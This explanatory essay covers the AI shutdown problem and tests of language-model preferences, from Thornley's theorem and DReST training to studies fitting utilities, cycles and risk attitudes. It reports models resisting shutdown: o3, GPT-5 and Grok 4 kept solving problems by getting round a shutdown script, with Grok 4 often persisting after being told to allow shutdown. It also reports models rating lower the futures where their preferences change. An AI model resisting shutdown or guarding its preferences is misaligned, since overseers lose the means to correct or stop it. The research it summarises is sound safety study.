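An expected-utility maximiser blocks its shutdown button if shutdown is worth less to it than running, and presses the button if shutdown is worth more. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) mentions an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in shutdown. This agent shuts itself down at the first opportunity, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

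At exactly 100 the agent is indifferent, but if a new customer raises the value of running to 101, the agent will block the button again. The designers could make the utility of shutdown automatically match the value of running. The agent would then have no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to spend anything on repairing it, so it would fail the third condition.

Elliott Thornley proved a general version of the dilemma in 2024. In Thorstad's account, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by backward induction. The agent must also prefer a higher chance of a lottery it likes better, and be indifferent to moving probability between lotteries it likes equally. It must not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Such an agent will reliably try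 to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change an agent's preference, because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the request leads the server's agent to assign a 5% probability to a disaster worth −3,000. Running is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55, so the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that respects human wishes may also care about having disobeyed a request, which violates the theorem's last assumption. Both replies work only if the agent has absorbed enough of what people care about. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue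 that the agent won't have done so. But designers who want a safeguard for an agent that hasn't absorbed those values can't rely on either reply.

### Training an agent not to compare lifetimes

The theorem does not assume completeness, and Thornley's proposed solution is to give it up. He wants agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (complete courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent would prefer earning 100 in a month to earning 90 in a month, but it would have a preferential gap between any one-month trajectory and any two-month trajectory, so higher earnings wouldn't make it favour the longer one.

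The gap is meant to protect the button in the following way. Suppose blocking the button costs 1 unit of earnings. Whether the agent runs for one month or two, it earns less over that time if it blocks the button. Blocking makes the longer run more likely, but the agent doesn't count that as a benefit. If it also rejects any option that is worse at every length, it will leave the button alone. (An earlier section covers whether somebody could exploit the gap.)

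Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train such agents in *gridworlds*, small mazes in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. Their reward function, called DReST, pays less for a length that the agent keeps choosing, which encourages it to vary. They measured the result with two scores:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (average coins collected at length *l*) / (most coins the agent could expect at length *l*)

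Both sums are over the available lengths *l*, and P(*l*) is how often the agent ends up with that length. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents trained with DReST scored close to the maximum on both measures. These mazes are far simpler than the settings language models work in, so the result shows mainly that the training method can produce the intended pattern of choices.

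Thorstad mainly objects that this pattern makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose a short run allows one coin and a long run allows two.

| | Always extends the run | Extends it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of coins | 2 | 1.5 |

Both agents get the maximum Usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If the long run allowed 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the other agent 100, and this gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. The gap matters most for jobs in which the agent should keep itself running, such as finishing a long data transfer before a planned restart. It matters less if people decide how long the agent runs and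 the agent only has to work well in the meantime.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Whether such training is worth that drawback depends partly on how often AI systems resist shutdown without it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. In Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to keep solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

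Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate at which they resisted it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to carry out the shutdown. These models may have been trying to finish an assigned task rather than to survive, and nothing serious was at stake. Even so, Grok 4 often kept working after being explicitly told to allow shutdown, which is what a shutdown button has to prevent.

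*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests more realistic situations by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. The agent can check whether the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. The researchers also analyse the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first, and whether the agents can tell they are being tested.

### An adviser that misreads the options

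An AI system can also have consistent, harmless preferences and still give bad advice because it misunderstands the question. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser that first interprets a menu of options and then recommends its favourite from the menu as interpreted.

One of their examples applies to the server. Suppose the adviser prefers installing the update to a staged rollout, and a staged rollout to postponing, but it reads "install" as "staged rollout", "staged rollout" as "postpone", and "postpone" as "install".

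| Options offered | Options as the adviser reads them | Recommendation | On offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | Staged rollout | Staged rollout | No |
| Staged rollout | Postpone | Postpone | No |
| Postpone | Install | Install | No |
| Install or staged rollout | Staged rollout or postpone | Staged rollout | Yes |
| Staged rollout or postpone | Postpone or install | Install | No |
| Install or postpone | Staged rollout or install | Install | Yes |
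| All three | All three | Install | Yes |

Four of the adviser's seven recommendations aren't on the menu, yet it meets all three consistency conditions that Kops and Tsakas set for this kind of choice. Its choices between pairs don't form a cycle. If it recommends the same option for a small menu and a larger one that contains it, it recommends that option for every menu in between. It also recommends a different option for each single-option menu. Meeting these conditions guarantees that one fixed ranking and one systematic relabelling explain all its recommendations, but the labels may still be wrong.

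The usual economic test is stricter. Someone who chooses one option when a second is available must never choose the second when the first is available. This adviser would fail because it recommends the staged rollout over installing when those are the only two options, but recommends installing when all three are available. Kops and Tsakas treat passing this test as equivalent to reading every menu correctly. But an adviser that answered "install" to every menu would also pass the test as they write it, so a tester should check separately that each recommendation is one of the available options.

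That check isn't enough by itself either. Kops and Tsakas show that if an adviser always recommends something on the menu, and the observer allows that it may have overlooked any of the other options, its recommendations are compatible with every possible ranking. An observer who can explain any odd choice as an oversight learns as little about the adviser's preferences as someone who fits a utility function to the twitching robot's movements learns about the robot.

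## How AI systems are tested for consistency, and what the tests find

Anyone who can redescribe the options afterwards can make any behaviour look consistent. Researchers who test language models therefore fix the options in advance, have the model choose between them many times, and check whether a single utility function fits the answers. The larger models rarely show circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But their answers also depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first, and the utilities that fit their answers may not predict how they behave in other tasks.

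### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They gave each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they began with a random sample, then concentrated on pairs that looked close in utility and involved events they had rarely compared.

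A model may answer "A" seven times and "B" three times, which no fixed utilities can explain. The researchers therefore used a *random-utility model*, in which each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. In the version they chose, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome *x* follows a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

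P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the answers. The researchers then check how well these numbers predict choices that they left out of the fitting.

Suppose the fitted means for the update are 0.9 for a working new version, 0 for the old version and −2.1 for a dead server, and the two variances in each comparison add up to 1. The model chooses the new version over the old one 82% of the time, and the old version over a dead server 98% of the time. The old version is 70% of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so these means are the familiar utilities of 100, 70 and 0 on a different scale.

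The distances on this scale come from how often the model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern got theirs from choices between gambles. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to training on comparisons therefore applies here too. If a model chooses one outcome over another every time, its answers show that the gap is large but not how large.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, could avoid most of the repetition by looking inside some of the models. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token *i* a score *u*ᵢ, and it then picks token A with probability

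P(A) = exp(*u*_A/τ) / Σ exp(*u*ᵢ/τ), summed over all tokens *i*.

The user sets the *temperature*, τ. Buchanan and Foster proved that sampling this way is the same as adding random noise proportional to τ to each score and picking the highest total. This gives another random-utility model, with a slightly different noise distribution from Thurstone's, and researchers can read the utilities directly from the scores.

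Some erratic answers therefore come from sampling rather than unstable preferences. If A scores 0.5 higher than B and these are the only likely answers, the model picks A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.2, and almost always near 0. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose scores were hidden, Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities mostly from repeated answers.

### Cycles

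A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, went up. The largest models produced a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They looked for cases in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, then checked whether it preferred the first to the third. A random chooser would do so half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7% of cases and the other eleven models in at least 95.7%. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, all twelve models favoured it.

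Because answers vary, a researcher must decide what a cycle is for a chooser that isn't always consistent. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two definitions. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The *mixture model* instead supposes that the chooser draws a complete, transitive ranking at random for each answer. For sets of up to five options, this implies that

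P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three options.

A system can satisfy the mixture model without having a transitive majority order, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a coding assistant picks speed, security or documentation with equal probability each time and ranks three libraries by that feature alone. The rankings, best first, are A-B-C for speed, B-C-A for security and C-A-B for documentation. Every answer comes from a transitive ranking, so the mixture model holds, but the majority choices form a cycle because the assistant picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. An assistant that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, has a transitive majority order but violates the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the model's limit of 1.

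Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the options ranged in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. People can prefer A to B, B to C, and yet C to A on such a list if they ignore small differences in probability between neighbours but notice the large difference between the ends. The researchers presented the gambles in six formats and calculated 600 Bayes factors, each comparing how well a transitive model, which rules out such cycles, and an unrestricted model explain the answers. They counted only 11 violations of transitivity, all in versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions.

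The untrained versions had no violations, but this doesn't make them more rational. A model that always picks the first option chooses each option in a pair exactly 50% of the time once researchers combine the two orders, which satisfies both definitions of transitivity. The same would be true of a model that tossed a coin. A low rate of cycles is therefore informative only if the model also has clear preferences.

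Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with their own set of questions. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. The researchers conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic experiments is "fundamentally ungrounded". This seems too strong given Buchanan and Foster's results, which came from models that did not reason before answering in the main test. However, Buchanan and Foster used the same simple format for every question and removed the effect of option order before scoring most of them.

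### Lotteries and probabilities

To test whether a model values lotteries by their expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. If the model values lotteries this way, the fitted means above give installing the update a utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−2.1) = 0.3, and the model should choose it over postponing about 62% of the time. The average difference between the fitted and expected utilities was smaller in more capable models.

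This result gives some support to the fitted scale. If the means put the outcomes in the right order but got the distances wrong, averaging them would give the wrong values for lotteries. Still, a model could pass by doing arithmetic with the probabilities in the prompt. The researchers therefore also tested the model on events whose probabilities it had to estimate. They compared its utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with an average over the possible candidates. The error again fell as capability rose, and its correlation with MMLU score was about −0.68.

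The second test depends on the model's beliefs as well as its values, but it can miss badly mistaken beliefs. If two candidates have utilities of 60 and 62, the probability-weighted average must lie between those values whatever each candidate's chance of winning. When the numbers don't match, the test can't show whether the probabilities or the utilities are wrong.

Tak and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, uses probabilities stated in the prompt. For each gamble, they estimated the guaranteed amount that the model treated as equal in value, then calculated how much weight it gave to the chance of winning. People typically give small probabilities too much weight, but the model's weights were close to the stated probabilities.

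Neither result shows that a model's own degrees of belief are consistent enough to avoid a Dutch book. To test this directly, a tester would ask the model for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, then check the answers against the addition rule and Bayes' rule. The tester would also have to check whether the model acts on the probabilities it states.

Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This alone doesn't violate the sure-thing principle, because the model may have put the unknown odds below 50%. To rule that out, a tester would also have to offer the opposite bet, as with Ellsberg's urn.

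### Order, extra options and wording

Buchanan and Foster also gave models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model scores 1 on this test if it gives both labels the same probability, and 0 if it always picks the same label. The table shows these scores alongside those for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last column is an estimate of risk aversion, explained below.

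| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
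| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |

Always picking A does no harm if A and B are the same, but it can do harm if they are only similar. In the seven models whose scores were visible, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened in the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs in which the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utilities ranked as equal.

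Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's habit of favoring one answer position as its way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. When there is no clear preference, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Counting such answers as a 50% preference for each outcome made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better. In Buchanan and Foster's figures, position matters most when the options are close, which fits this interpretation.

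Averaging an AI agent's answers over both orders of the options measures its preferences fairly, but overstates how consistent its choices will be at work, where it usually sees the options once, in one order. A seller who knew that an agent favoured the first option could list a slightly worse deal first each time, and the agent might gradually trade away what it had. Nobody in these studies tried this, and position had no effect when one portfolio was clearly better.

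This kind of error is systematic. Lowering the temperature removes the random variation in a model's answers but leaves its preference for one position. Having the model explain its reasoning first doesn't reliably help. Buchanan and Foster tried this with four small models, and the estimated effect of position grew in all of them, although Qwen 3's preference also switched from the first option to the second. Reasoning made most of the models more decisive in general, so it's fairer to compare the position effect with the effect of an extra percentage point of return, holding the penalty for risk fixed. For Llama 3.1 (8B), being listed first had the same effect as about 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning and 14.4 with it.

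Most models scored low on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing the first over the second. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

This is a strict test, because the odds can change without changing which of the two portfolios the model prefers. The score also depends on how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) that differed only in how strongly utility was meant to affect their choices. Making this effect four times as strong lowered the score from 0.948 to 0.496. Gemma 4 reacted more strongly to differences in utility than any other model in the main test, which may account for part of its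 low score. Across the twelve models in the table, the correlation between the scores for identical options and irrelevant alternatives is only about 0.24, although Buchanan and Foster write that the two rise and fall together.

Wording can also change the answers. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels and phrasings, and in the middle of long programming logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. However, a high correlation over hundreds of varied outcomes mostly shows that large differences, such as the one between receiving $10 and an asteroid strike, are stable. The correlation can stay high even when a model's trade-off between two particular things changes a lot, and Buchanan and Foster found such changes in attitudes to risk.

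### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has a utility of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

All twelve models had a positive β, which means they were risk-averse, but β varied by a factor of nearly four. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while another has 10% and 30%. A model should prefer the second if its β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057, so GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, should pick the second and GPT-4o, with 0.007, should pick the first. Switching from one model to the other to save money would therefore also change the investment policy.

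The estimates depend on how the prompt presents the portfolios. When the prompt used full sentences, Llama 3.1 (8B) had a β of 0.0091. When the researchers put the same numbers in a compact list, it fell to 0.00015, which is hard to distinguish from no risk aversion. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and the other open models changed less. All the estimates remained positive, so it is fair to describe every model as risk-averse, but the degree depends on the prompt as well as the model.

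In a different test, Tak and colleagues found almost no risk aversion in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. They offered it choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout became higher. The utility curve that fitted its choices was nearly a straight line. Several differences could explain the contrast with Buchanan and Foster's results, including the reasoning, the size of the model and the prompts, which involved a year's investments in one test and a few dollars in the other.

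Tak and colleagues also changed the model's attitude to risk by giving it an emotion. It refused every gamble in the range they tested when prompted to act afraid, and took more gambles when prompted to act angry, including some whose average payout was below the sure amount. Adding a fear signal directly to the model's internal activity had a milder effect, and its choices still depended on the size of the payout. Both methods slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A risk test under neutral conditions may therefore not predict how an agent will behave after reading an alarming message.

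Developers can also choose a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the choice probabilities implied by a target β, then tested it on new portfolios. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These are close enough for most purposes, but the reported standard errors put both targets just outside the 95% confidence intervals, contrary to the paper's claim. The trained models also treated identical options almost equally, with scores of 0.99. Because the training explicitly penalised position effects and changes caused by irrelevant alternatives, this result shows that developers can train away a known inconsistency, but not that a clear goal removes it automatically.

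Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with broader values. They used a larger language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to share the assembly's preferences. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Discounting

Mazeika and colleagues measured how much models discount future money by offering them $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they used the model's choices to estimate the later sum equivalent to $1,000 today. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as capability increased. They excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

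This experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would abandon its plans. Every question compared a payment now with a later one, and hyperbolic weights cause changes of plan only in an agent that measures delay from the current day each time it chooses. To find a reversal, a tester would have to offer, say, $1,000 in 12 months or $1,100 in 13, and then offer the same two payments again when the first is due. The tester would also have to tell the model that a year has passed, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier plan to keep.

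### What the tests count as completeness

The two main studies define "completeness" differently, and neither definition matches the Completeness axiom. Mazeika and colleagues measure how strongly a model favours one outcome over another when asked repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. Larger models showed stronger preferences. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes satisfies the axiom and would score badly on this measure. Buchanan and Foster measure the probability that a model gives one of the allowed answers. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored only 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, which may reflect its formatting more than its preferences.

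Neither measure can detect a preferential gap. An agent with a gap between two options still has to answer "A" or "B", and the fitted utilities can reproduce its pattern of answers. Suppose the server's agent prefers losing 59 minutes of orders to losing 60, but has a gap between each of these and losing 20 addresses. It picks 59 minutes over 60 in 92% of answers, and picks each option about half the time when either is paired with the addresses. Thurstone's formula fits this well with means of 0.1 for losing 59 minutes, −0.1 for losing 60 and 0 for losing the addresses, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The fitted probabilities are 92% for picking 59 minutes over 60, 52% for 59 minutes over the addresses, and 48% for 60 minutes over the addresses. The formula represents the gap as a very noisy utility for losing the addresses, so a researcher who looked only at how well it fitted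 would see nothing wrong.

Slightly improving one option, as described earlier, would help the tester tell a gap from indifference. A model that still chose each option about equally often might just be unsure how bad losing the addresses would be, rather than have a gap, so the tester should supply the missing details and repeat the test. The test matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal because a model that picks short and long runs equally often could be indifferent between them, and then a small reward for staying on would be enough to make it resist shutdown.

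### Whether the utilities guide behaviour

Some fitted utilities would be alarming if they determined what a model did. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o values saving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, the model's utilities closely fitted *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of people. By comparing these curves, they estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the model values lotteries by their expected utility, the curves also imply that it is very risk-averse. It should be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss between saving 10 and saving 1,000.

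In another test, researchers asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. More capable models gave lower ratings to futures in which they had lost their strongest preferences. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but the models only compared descriptions and had no opportunity to resist a change to their preferences.

There is some evidence that the utilities also predict choices in less artificial settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the answers with each model's fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The models also seemed to value some situations for what they lead to. In 20 short scenarios, the researchers tried to explain a model's utilities for two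 starting situations by the average value of the possible endings, weighted by probability, as in a Markov decision process. This explanation fit larger models better, but it failed when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom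 third of the model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

Three other language models compared each pair of texts without being told which outcome each text was written for. In 8,400 comparisons, they picked the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

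| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The other comparisons show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that the models could produce them. Telling the models to try harder improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. This rules out the explanation that a better outcome made no difference because effort has no downside for a model, which would therefore do its best for any outcome it liked. Offering a preferred outcome didn't improve the work even compared with the plain prompt used in the effort test. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason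 first on the essay task.

The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences of winning did have some effect on their work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to refuse to support, so this effect may come from that training rather than from the kind of preference that the choice tests measure.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers in choice tests are not evidence of goals that motivate a model in other settings. Their experiment supports this for the quality of written work, but its implications for decisions are less clear, because a model's preferences could affect those without any extra effort. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they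 performed tasks. An assistant could work equally carefully for every beneficiary and still recommend the charity it ranks highest. Models may also not believe that the sponsor is real, and none of the tests offered them a real outcome.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 23 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. Song and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and 3. Buchanan and Foster included more recent models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, but restricted the main test to models that answer without reasoning. Tak and colleagues compared several families of models on the axioms but did their detailed work on Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards. Zhou and Ackerman used the most recent set of models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and say they left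 out the latest frontier models because of cost. None of these studies lists Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the decision theory tests described earlier, and stronger models have come out since.

The trends Mazeika and colleagues found suggest that newer models would have fewer cycles and value lotteries more accurately. But they measured capability with MMLU, which hardly distinguishes current models because their scores are so close to the maximum. The rate of cycles was also already below 1% in the best models of 2024, which leaves little room for improvement. Position effects are harder to predict. Mazeika and colleagues found that they became rarer in larger models, yet in 2026 Claude 4.6 Sonnet still put nearly all its probability on one label when the two portfolios were the same.

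Current systems mostly work by reasoning at length and taking many actions in a row, while the choice tests usually allow only a single token. A model that prefers A to B in one token might no longer have that preference after a page of reasoning, or might reach different conclusions on different attempts. Buchanan and Foster say they measured the default preference a model has before it reasons, and they leave open whether it persists after longer reasoning.
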